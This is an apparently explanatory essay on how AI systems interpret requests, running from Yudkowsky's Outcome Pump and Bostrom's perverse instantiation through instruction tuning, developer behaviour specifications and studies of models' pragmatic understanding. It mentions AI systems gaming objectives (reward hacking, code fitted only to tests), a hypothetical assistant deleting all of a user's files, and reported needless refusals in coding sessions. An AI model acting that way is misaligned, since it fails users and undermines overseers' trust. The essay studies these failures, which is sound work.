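In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He holds up a photo of her, which the Pump's scanners use to pick out her whole body. Then he sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. He shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and presses Enter. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, away from where the building's centre had been.

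The shout makes no difference because the Pump cannot process English. Its only instruction is a formula about distance, and the explosion satisfies it well.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and resets almost every future in which the user presses it. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes him first. The button was meant to rule out futures that the user would regret, but it only rules out those in which he presses it. If a terrible outcome still happens, the user was probably unable to reach the button.

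If the user forbids explosions, his mother instead falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He can forbid that too, and Yudkowsky parodies the wish the user might end up with. It rules out exploding the building, letting its walls crumble, and waiting until the fire is out for a rescue worker to remove the body. The parody targets the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members tried to write wishes without loopholes. Lieber made much the same complaint about English statutes.

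The user wanted his mother to live, but his formula left that out. He also cared about her health and her state of mind. He would rather have a fireman lead her out than have a giant purple monster seize her, though he would choose the monster over the fire. He would let the family dog die to save her, but would prefer to save both. Yudkowsky saw no end to this list and concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

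He thought that people miss the danger because they never consider plans they would find appalling. Nobody who asks a neighbour for help thinks of adding "without blowing up the house". As evidence from outside fiction, he cited a mistake by some early biologists, who had argued that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. They had thought only of the solution they would have used themselves. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females.

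The conclusion about an entire human morality is probably too strong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that mistakes tend to matter least where a person's preferences are hardest to work out. Suppose someone wishes for a long life, and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The wisher would hardly mind if it chose wrongly. Being turned into a fungal colony would upset him far more, but the genie could also predict that much more easily. So a genie could be worth asking without knowing every detail of what people value. The Pump, however, has no information about the user's values except what he puts into the formula.

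### How strongly the wish selects

Yudkowsky's story does not mention how likely each outcome was before the user pressed Enter. This matters because the Pump only changes the odds among futures that could have happened anyway.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the mother has a 1 in 20 chance of an ordinary rescue, by a neighbour or a fire crew, and a 1 in a million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. Before the wish, the rescue is 50,000 times as likely as the explosion, so the explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if the wish gives it more than 50,000 times as much weight as the rescue.

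A wish for distance need not do that. Suppose the chance of surviving the reset is proportional to her distance from the building. If a rescuer would carry her 50 metres and an explosion would throw her 200, the wish makes the explosion only four times more likely relative to the rescue, and the rescue is still 12,500 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion would have to throw her 2,500 kilometres to become as likely as the rescue.

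A steeper formula gives a different result. The table compares two wishes that rank the outcomes in the same order but differ in how strongly they select. The numbers are invented and the results rounded.

| Outcome | Ordinary chance | Survives reset, mild wish | Result, mild wish | Survives reset, strong wish | Result, strong wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
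| Someone rescues her | 5% | 1 in 10 | 98% | 1 in a million | 5% |
| An explosion throws her clear | 1 in a million | Always | 1 in 5,000 | Always | 95% |

With the mild wish, she almost certainly gets out alive, even though the formula still says nothing about keeping her alive.

Some readers have therefore objected that Yudkowsky was wrong to call every wish unsafe. They argue that the danger comes from selecting too hard or from wishing for something very improbable. AI researchers later proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions instead of choosing the single best one. If the Pump picked at random from the 5% of futures in which the mother ends up farthest away, it would produce an ordinary rescue 49,999 times out of 50,000.

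Even the regret button helps a little here. If the user would manage to press it after 999 of every 1,000 explosions, the chance of an explosion without a press is only one in a billion. The wish would then have to give the explosion 50 million times as much weight as the rescue.

The reply to this objection is that the device is useful because it selects strongly. With a 1 in 20 chance of rescue, she has some hope even without a Pump. But suppose the building is remote and the chance is 1 in 10 million. Then even a wish for her simply to be outside, at any distance, makes the explosion ten times as likely as a rescue. Picking at random from the best 5% of futures would avoid the explosion, but would almost always leave her in the fire. Like Yudkowsky's weak genies, this method would be safe because it would do very little.

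The objection refutes the claim that no wish is safe. But people would most want a powerful machine for things that are very unlikely to happen without one, such as a cure for a disease that nobody can treat, and the reply is much stronger in those cases. The user also doesn't know the real odds, and may think an explosion is a one-in-a-million event when gas is already leaking into the basement.

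### The golem genie and the frozen smile

The Outcome Pump's user is in a hurry and measures his mother's safety by her distance from a building. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that more time to think would not solve the problem. It imagines an unstoppably powerful genie that promises to return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has one ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

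Some early AI safety writers called this literal genie the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. In their example, from a Terry Pratchett novel, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it has both "superpower", meaning it uses extremely efficient methods that nobody would expect, and "literalness", meaning it follows precise rules and has no common sense.

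The two researchers, both at MIRI, then considered how an extremely powerful AI might act on several well-known moral theories. If its goal were to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single, maximally pleasant experience. To minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. To satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire human brains so that people wanted only to lie on the ground. The researchers also considered giving it a list of rules, but rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation.

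Muehlhauser and Helm presented these thought experiments as aids to intuition, alongside evidence from psychology and neuroscience. The experiments show that careful wording would not be enough, because philosophers have worked on these theories for centuries. But much of the horror comes from the superpower, since a person with ordinary means who believes in maximising pleasure might give money to a hospital.

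John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, restated the argument as a set of premises. If something is vastly more powerful than people and has goals that undermine theirs, doom is likely to follow, and a superintelligent AI would probably fit both descriptions. Danaher pointed out that the argument assumes engineers can write a machine's goals separately from the machinery that carries them out, which may not be true in practice. The thought experiment assumes they can, because the Golem Genie has its superpower before anyone gives it principles.

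In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave this kind of failure its best-known name, *perverse instantiation*. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains that the term means an AI achieves its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, the final goal is "Make us smile", and the AI paralyses people's facial muscles "into constant beaming smiles".

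Danaher, also writing for the IEET, agrees with Yudkowsky about why the goal sounds harmless. People's biases and filters keep them from thinking of the paralysis, so they imagine an AI that tells good jokes. Changing the goal from smiles to happiness does not fix the problem, since the AI could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

A method can be unforeseen without being perverse. The checkers program beat its programmer by playing in ways he had not anticipated, and he was presumably pleased. People would also welcome a new medicine that no chemist had thought of. But the programmers would reject the frozen smiles on sight. A safeguard that blocked every unforeseen method would also block the medicine.

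### A literal listener or a literal optimiser

The genie comparison conflates two problems that could arise. A *literal listener* receives a request in words and misses what the speaker meant, which better interpretation would fix. A *literal optimiser* pursues a badly written objective exactly as written and may not understand language at all. Teaching the Outcome Pump English would not have saved the mother unless someone had also used that understanding to set the reset probabilities.

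Genies in stories take spoken wishes, so the comparison suggests a listener even when the writer means an optimiser. Programmers can make a literal listener, such as a robot that brings a dictionary when someone at a wedding asks for "a few words", or a literal optimiser, such as the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards. Researchers now call the vacuum cleaner's behaviour *reward hacking*.

Wiener made both claims. The magic he described, which grants "what you ask for", is a literal listener, and he also blamed bad results on incomplete communication between people and machines. But the machines in his examples are optimisers. Nobody speaks to the bottle factory, and the war-game machine plays for victory as its program defines it. He made the second claim most directly when he wrote that a "goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals".

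Yudkowsky's claim was about an optimiser, and he stated that "The user interface doesn't take English inputs." In 2001 he had written that a real Friendly AI "should be sensitive to programmers' intent", which suggests he thought machines might eventually work out what people meant. In 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay saying that it concerned the complexity of what an AI would have to value, not what it could understand.

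Muehlhauser and Helm came closest to describing something that listens to commands. They imagined a "precise, instruction-following genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". But they compared it to an AI that optimises for a goal system its programmers give it, a utility function that assigns a value to each state of the world. Such an AI need not understand anything in the ordinary sense. Because they treated the two as analogous, a reader could easily conclude that the danger lay in how the AI would interpret its instructions.

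Bostrom's example can be misread in the same way, because "Make us smile" looks like something a person might say to a machine. But Bostrom also described a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and is "looking for a utility function" to express it. Even an AI that understood him perfectly would not help if it could not turn its understanding of happiness into an objective. In 2014, nobody knew how to write happiness as code, so the programmer would have had to settle for something easier to measure, such as smiles.

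## How did language models come to follow intent, and why do developers sometimes make them more literal?

Bostrom's programmer could not turn his understanding of happiness into a formula. Developers of language models avoided this problem by having the models learn from people. They trained the models on human writing, then on examples of people carrying out requests, and then on people's judgments of the models' own answers. This worked well enough that developers now have to decide how much a model should infer from a request, and they have sometimes chosen to have models infer less than before.

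### What predicting text teaches

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point the model gives every possible token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

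If the model gave the right token a 25% chance, the loss is about 1.39. At 50% it is about 0.69.

The training text contains many requests and people's responses to them. In a novel, someone asks a guest whether he could close the door, and the guest gets up to close it. On a forum, someone words a question badly, and a stranger answers the intended question. A model that predicts such passages well has to learn some of the pattern Grice described, whether or not it goes through his steps.

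But on the web, a request can be followed by something other than an answer. One sample prompt from OpenAI's early work is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Five ideas might come next, but the line might also be one of twenty exercises in a self-help workbook, in which case the best prediction is another exercise. For this reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the objective of predicting web text "misaligned" with the intended objective of following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

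OpenAI trained GPT-3 through pretraining alone, so users learned to phrase requests as text for it to continue. They might type several questions with answers and leave the last answer blank. To build a model that followed plain instructions, OpenAI had to pay people to write some, because customers didn't often send them to GPT-3.

### Examples and ratings

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in two further stages. For the first, now usually called *instruction tuning*, they hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, to write good answers to about 13,000 requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the labelers themselves. The model trained on these requests and answers by predicting the next token, as it had on web text, but here every request was followed by an attempt to carry it out.

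The choice of training requests mattered a good deal. Other researchers had already built training collections by adding instructions to existing language datasets, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these, FLAN and T0, for comparison. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline model 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the model trained on FLAN and 27% for the one trained on T0. The existing datasets leaned towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as sorting texts into categories. Only 3.5% of the customers' requests were for sorting of this kind, while about 57% asked the model to write something or come up with ideas.

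The next stage was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Labelers ranked several of the models' answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The scores have a definite meaning:

chance that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Labelers should prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also penalised the language model for moving too far from the version they had started with. The reward model only approximates the labelers' taste, and selecting too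 hard for a high score can produce answers that no labeler would like, much as a strong enough wish produced the gas explosion.

Ranking a model's own answers shows it where they go wrong, which an example of one good answer does not. People can also often recognise a better answer than they could write.

The researchers asked labelers to infer as best they could what each prompt's writer wanted, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Under the guidelines, a helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it wrong. It could ask for clarification if an instruction was too confusing, but it should not take "football" to mean the American game or assume extra context that the user had not supplied. So labelers could already mark a model down for reading too much into a request as well as too little.

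The labelers were not the users, however, and usually had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt alone. If they misjudged this, the model learned their mistake. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were fitting the model mostly to their labelers' preferences and their own.

In the best-known result, labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

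The small model won because training had changed how it responded to requests. It is unlikely to have had more knowledge than GPT-3 of any subject, including people. GPT-3 also did better with the worked examples, which suggests that it could often have produced the answer people wanted but usually didn't. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its training requests included very few of either. It seems to have learned something fairly general about doing what people ask.

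Labelers' preferences are a loose measure of a model's understanding, since labelers may prefer an answer because it is clearer or more truthful. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required using only the supplied text, and labelers presumably liked that. It still made simple mistakes, such as treating a question's false premise as true. But labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so it had not merely learned the quirks of the labelers who produced that data.

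Developers still use versions of these stages. They have also added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes tests. This training sometimes rewards the wrong behavior.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for now

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Several of their examples come from programming.

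| Request | What would miss the point | What Claude should do |
|---|---|---|
| "a word that means happy" | Giving a single word, which may be too literal | Offer several |
| Improve the flow of an essay | Changing what the essay argues, which is too liberal | Leave the content largely alone |
| Fix a bug | Keeping quiet about other bugs it notices | Point them out, without necessarily fixing them |
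| "edit my code so the tests don't fail" | Writing code that works only for those particular tests | Find a general solution, or admit that it can't |

Claude should also respect standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a user who wants a program fixed probably doesn't want the fix written in a different programming language. This is much like Wittgenstein's example of the speaker and the dice. But Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

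OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide and act for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argued that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but not the only one.

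Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that purely literal obedience breaks down in situations that the people using or governing a model had not fully foreseen. OpenAI is also wary of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email they might later regret, the model can point this out and help them think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

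The Spec includes a case where two requests from the same person conflict. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the August and October versions, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. The model violates the Spec if it simply places the order, because that ignores the earlier request, or if it flatly refuses, because that stretches the earlier request too far. It should find out whether the user means this as an exception.

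OpenAI also controls how much a model may infer by ranking its rules. The model can set aside the lowest-ranked rules, called Guidelines, if context alone makes the user's wish clear enough. Rules at the next rank up, User, apply until the user explicitly overrides them. For instance, users can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not supply one because it guesses that they would enjoy it. The Spec also requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context, such as earlier conversations, may never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

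OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agree about interpretation: neither wants a model that reads instructions too literally or strays too far from them. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Askell and Carlsmith say they generally favour judgment over strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation.

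Both documents describe how the developers want models to behave, and the models fall short. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. When OpenAI tested compliance with earlier versions, GPT-4o scored 72% and the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, but these figures cover every kind of behaviour in the document, not only interpretation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

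### The literalness of Claude Opus 4.7

On 16 April 2026, three months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. It wrote in the launch notes that the model was substantially better at following instructions, and that this could break prompts written for earlier models. Those models had "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely", whereas Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally". Anthropic told users to revise their prompts and the software around them.

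The notes describe two changes as if they were one. A model that stops skipping parts of an instruction is better whether it is judged on literal or intended readings, but only some users benefit when it stops filling in what they left out.

Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, a guide for ordinary users, recommends rereading any standing instructions, such as "be brief" or "skip the obvious parts", which the model may now follow more precisely. Someone who wrote "be brief" because an earlier model was long-winded may find the new one too terse.

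The company's prompting guide for developers has a clearer example. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, the model does not extend an instruction from one case to others on its own, so a user should write "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one." A human assistant who formatted only the first section of a report would seem slow to understand or annoyed.

According to gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), developers often put "find all issues" and "only report high-severity issues" in the same code review prompt. Opus 4.7 follows the second phrase more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, so it can report fewer of the real bugs. Earlier models had presumably reported some borderline bugs, and developers had come to rely on this. A developer who wants everything can ask for every bug with a severity rating and sort them afterwards.

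Many users were unhappy. In another post, gu-log (2026) reported that Reddit filled with threads asking whether Opus 4.7 was a step backwards, and that Opus 4.6 ranked above it for instruction following on LM Arena, a site where people vote between answers. The post compares Opus 4.7 to a new colleague who does sharper work than the old one when given full context, but takes an unclear brief literally. Huryn (2026), in *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, summed up the change as "4.6 guessed. 4.7 stopped guessing." He listed improvements in coding, creative writing and structured work, and a decline in following vague prompts.

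Anthropic and the Arena voters could both be right. A voter who types a vague request rewards good guessing, which is a different skill from the one a company needs after spending a week on a prompt. One early tester quoted by Anthropic praised the model's "strict instruction following" for long coding jobs, and reported that it solved 13% more of a set of 93 coding tasks than Opus 4.6. That figure reflects everything that changed between the two models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of literalness alone.

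The blogger at rentierdigital blamed the change for needless refusals in coding sessions, where Anthropic's software was inserting a loosely worded safety reminder. According to the blogger, older models had inferred the condition that the reminder left out, while Opus 4.7 applied the reminder as written. This is one person's diagnosis, and a bug that inserted the reminder where it didn't belong may have been as much to blame. Still, literalness could plausibly cause this kind of problem, because the user could not see or rewrite the instruction.

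It is hard to tell how far Anthropic set out to make the model literal. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, the company said that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who missed the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models might have to request it. So it had been choosing precision for some time. But the 2026 launch notes introduce the broken prompts with the word "Interestingly", which sounds more like something the company noticed than something it planned. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's advice to programmers published the same day, said that the model handled ambiguity better than its predecessor.

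Those claims are compatible if the model is good at choosing between readings of an unclear instruction but reluctant to extend a clear one. The model is also most literal at low effort settings, where it reasons less before answering and may skip working out what the user left unsaid.

Later models may differ again. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists instruction following among the differences between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not among the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. There seems to be no public statement about the current Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that is as plain as the one from April. For Astra, released in November 2026, the best guide to OpenAI's aims is the October Model Spec, in which the company asks for more than literal reading.

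### Is a literal model better?

The best argument for a literal model is that people can predict what it will do. A company may run one prompt on thousands of documents a day, and if the model guesses at what the prompt leaves out, it may guess differently from one document to the next. With a literal model, the result depends more on words that the company controls. When something goes wrong, the company can find the phrase responsible and change it. Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules have similar advantages over judgment, since they make violations easier to spot and manipulation harder.

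Reading a prompt generously also hides mistakes in it. The same objection to accepting faulty expressions appears in the textbook passage about Lisp. It also applies to the safety reminder, whose wording was loose for months before anybody had reason to notice.

Literal reading also gives users more control, because the more a model reads into a request, the more its behaviour depends on its developer's idea of what people want. OpenAI makes a related argument for having models obey a chain of command. It says that training them to choose which instructions to follow according to OpenAI's own view of the social good would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is about obedience, but it also bears on interpretation, because a model that reinterprets an instruction freely enough is in effect not following it.

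Lieber's point about the soup meat, that nobody can write down every condition, counts against literal models. With a literal model, the user rather than the developer has to anticipate the conditions, and some users can do this better than others. A programmer with a test suite can revise a prompt until it works, but someone who types a single question about a tenancy agreement may not know what they left out. OpenAI's objection to literal models is strongest for such users, because the conditions people fail to state are often ones they did not foresee.

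The literal reading can also be the less cautious one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Deleting them satisfies the literal request, but a model that accounted for why people tidy things would have done less damage.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A model can use everything it knows to work out what a request means and still do no more than the request covers. In Askell and Carlsmith's bug example, Claude has to understand that the user wants the whole program to work in order to mention the other bugs, but it doesn't have to fix them without being asked. Grice's helper likewise knows that the car needs mending, but hands over just the four screws.

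Mistakes caused by this kind of restraint are usually easier to correct than those caused by overreach. If a model formats only the first section, the user can see that the others are unfinished and ask for the rest, whereas unrequested changes scattered through a long document are harder to find and undo. The code review is an exception, because a developer who reads a short list of serious bugs can't tell which others the model found and left out.

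## How accurately do current models work out what people mean?

In 2022, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested language models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions and found that a model's success depended on how its developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further after pretraining). In *PILAPS* (2026), Cao, Korhonen and Liu gave an adapted version of this test to eight newer models. For example, if someone invited to a party replies that she has a lot of work to do, the correct reading is no. Guessing would get half the items right. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86% of the English items right, and the other seven models got between 63% and 75%.

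The best models now interpret ordinary hints about as accurately as people do. They score lower on recorded conversation, and some are slow to detect when a usual inference doesn't hold for a particular speaker. None of this research covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which probably do better.

### Hints and indirect requests

Cao and colleagues also tested hinted requests, such as "The kitchen is a bit warm", which may be a request to open a window. The models had to choose the intended meaning from four options. Gemini chose correctly 97% of the time in English and every time in Chinese, and even a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 88% in English. Each percentage is based on a small number of invented scenes, so a difference of a few points means little.

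For a harder test, the researchers took dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. They asked about jokes, irony, and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims to make a point. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The English results for three of the models were:

| | Jokes | Irony | Broken maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
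| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |

Gemini did better than the native speakers on all three. Its results may partly reflect memorisation, because the scripts are online and the correct ending of each joke was the original punchline. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognise but kept the dialogue's wording.

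Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots and asked 51 people whether each sender wanted information, wanted guidance on what to do, or was mainly expressing a feeling. In their scheme, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is a request for guidance, although it doesn't ask for anything. Five models then sorted the same messages. GPT-4o matched the people's most common answer on 26 of the 30, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is no better than guessing among three categories. Larger models generally did better, as they also did in an earlier study that compared models with a larger group of people.

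On a typical message, about 72% of the participants chose the most common answer, so GPT-4o, at 87%, probably matched the majority more often than the average participant did. All five models are now old.

Hota and Jokinen also tested whether people prefer answers that address the implied request. Several models answered each message twice, once with a note in the prompt about what the sender wanted and once without. When 84 people rated the answers on five-point scales, those written with the note scored a few tenths of a point higher for relevance, and usually for quality. Another 29 people compared ten pairs of answers side by side and chose the one written with the note 67.6% of the time.

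That last figure is weak evidence about answers in general, because the researchers had picked only pairs whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points. The note also stated the intent, so the models did not have to infer it. Users seem to prefer an answer to the implied request, at least modestly, but the experiment doesn't show how often a model would give one without such a note.

### Recorded conversation, silence and pictures

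Most test items are invented, and real conversation is less tidy. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) included 50 remarks from recorded telephone conversations. One speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf near home. People recognised 78% of these implications. The best model recognised 60%, and all the others did worse than guessing. The gap was smaller on invented two-line exchanges, where people scored 91% and GPT-5.4, in its reasoning mode, scored 81%.

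The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. People rated the implied statement's likelihood on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating above that person's average as correct, but the models had to choose between "true" and "false". A careful reader could think it quite likely that the family plays golf there and still hesitate to call it true.

Some of the models' successes are doubtful too. "Some places nail them for tax" implies that not all places do. Two models judged every implication of this kind correctly even when the prompt left out the remark, so they must have been relying on what is usually true.

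Models also have trouble with nonverbal hints. According to *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026), most models understand spoken replies nearly as well as people do, but they interpret silence correctly only 45% of the time, compared with 91% for people. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on indirect requests that make sense only with a picture of the scene. Accuracy fell as the requests became more indirect, and most models did worse in Korean than in English. These weaknesses matter less for typed commands than for household robots, whose owners may look at an open door to hint that they want it closed.

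### Reading too little and reading too much

When the models in Cao and colleagues' study misread a remark, they usually took it too literally. Literal readings made up 79% of their errors on the invented English scenes, and more than 84% of their errors on indirect requests and irony in both languages. People also misread remarks literally, but less often. For irony in the Chinese comedy, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the native speakers'.

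Prompting the models to consider the speaker's state of mind before answering made literal readings a smaller share of the errors. But some models avoided the literal reading only to choose a different wrong one, and Gemini's overall score fell slightly.

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) found that models often made the opposite mistake, choosing a stronger reading of a question than the scene supported. The study kept each question's wording fixed, changed the scene around it, and had models choose among five readings. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing games. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, it means she hasn't done hers.

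In one scene, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People thought the parent wanted the volume down, but a model interpreted the request as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music.

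On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, the highest of twelve models, while people averaged 88%. This comparison also favours people. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with the human readers on them, and GPT-4o reached 82% on the full set. Arai and Ren had also kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed, so if the human average comes from the same people, it could not have been below 80%.

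The two studies found different errors partly because they gave models different wrong answers to choose from. Cao and colleagues usually included a literal reading among a few alternatives. Most of the wrong answers in Arai and Ren's study were things the same question would imply in another scene, so a model had more ways to read too much into the question.

Sometimes the literal reading is the right one. "Can you open the window?" is normally a request. But if the handle is broken, both people know it, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window will still open. The reasoning that turned "Could you close the door?" into a request doesn't apply, because the speaker would learn something new from a "yes".

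In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) built 200 simulated scenes of this kind and varied which of the two characters knew about the obstacle. GPT-4o-mini often chose an action that did not fit what the characters knew. The test is demanding because the words alone don't reveal the answer. However, they tested only this one small model, in November 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

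### When a speaker breaks the pattern

The usual inference may also fail for some speakers. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this. A model follows written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks on a nine-by-nine grid, and some instructions leave out a colour or a number. Earlier research had found that people normally fill such a gap, without any prompting, by matching whatever they built last.

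The instructions come from two speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when this inference will supply it. Literal Lisa also leaves out details that the builder cannot recover, so the inference gives the right result for only four of her twelve incomplete instructions. The details she does state are always correct.

In one trial, the speaker asks for four green blocks stacked to the right of the middle square, and then says, "Stack blue blocks to the right of the green ones," which can be read in two ways.

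- **Literal reading.** The words settle the colour and the position. "Blocks" is plural, so there must be at least two, and the grid allows stacks of up to five. The blue stack could therefore be two, three, four or five blocks high.
- **Reading in context.** The blue stack should match the green one, so it is four blocks high.

After each attempt, the builder sees the structure that the speaker had in mind. If Pia gave this instruction, the structure has four blue blocks. If Lisa gave it, the structure might have only two, so a builder who stacked four would have followed the wording and still built the wrong thing. A good builder should learn to doubt its inference about the number of blocks when Lisa is speaking, while still trusting that they are blue.

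Bila and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 through 30 sessions each. Every session had 20 instructions from each speaker, eight complete and twelve incomplete. After building each structure, the model rated its certainty that it was the right one from 1 to 4. The table shows the results for the incomplete instructions.

| Model | Followed the inference with Pia | Followed it with Lisa | How much less certain with Lisa |
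|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 points |

All three models interpreted Pia's instructions well without being told how to fill the gaps. They also built more than 95% of the complete instructions correctly, with almost full confidence, whichever speaker gave them. Their confidence in Lisa's instructions therefore fell only for the details they had to infer, as it should.

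The models differed in how far their certainty fell. GPT-5.1 behaved most like the people who had done the same task in an earlier study. It became less certain as the trials with Lisa went on, and its certainty recovered quickly when Pia took over. Gemini also became less certain with Lisa, but it stayed that way with Pia, which people rarely did. Claude responded to Lisa and Pia in almost the same way.

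Matching the last structure may be a reasonable choice with Lisa, because it is right a third of the time. If her other answers in the blue-block example were spread evenly over the three remaining heights, each would be right only about 22% of the time, so four blocks would still be the best single guess. A sensible builder could keep making that guess while becoming much less sure of it. Some people did this, while others started guessing at random.

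Claude's 92.4% with Lisa therefore doesn't prove that it made a mistake. Its confidence is better evidence of one, because it still rated its certainty at about 3.2 out of 4 on instructions where the inference failed two times out of three.

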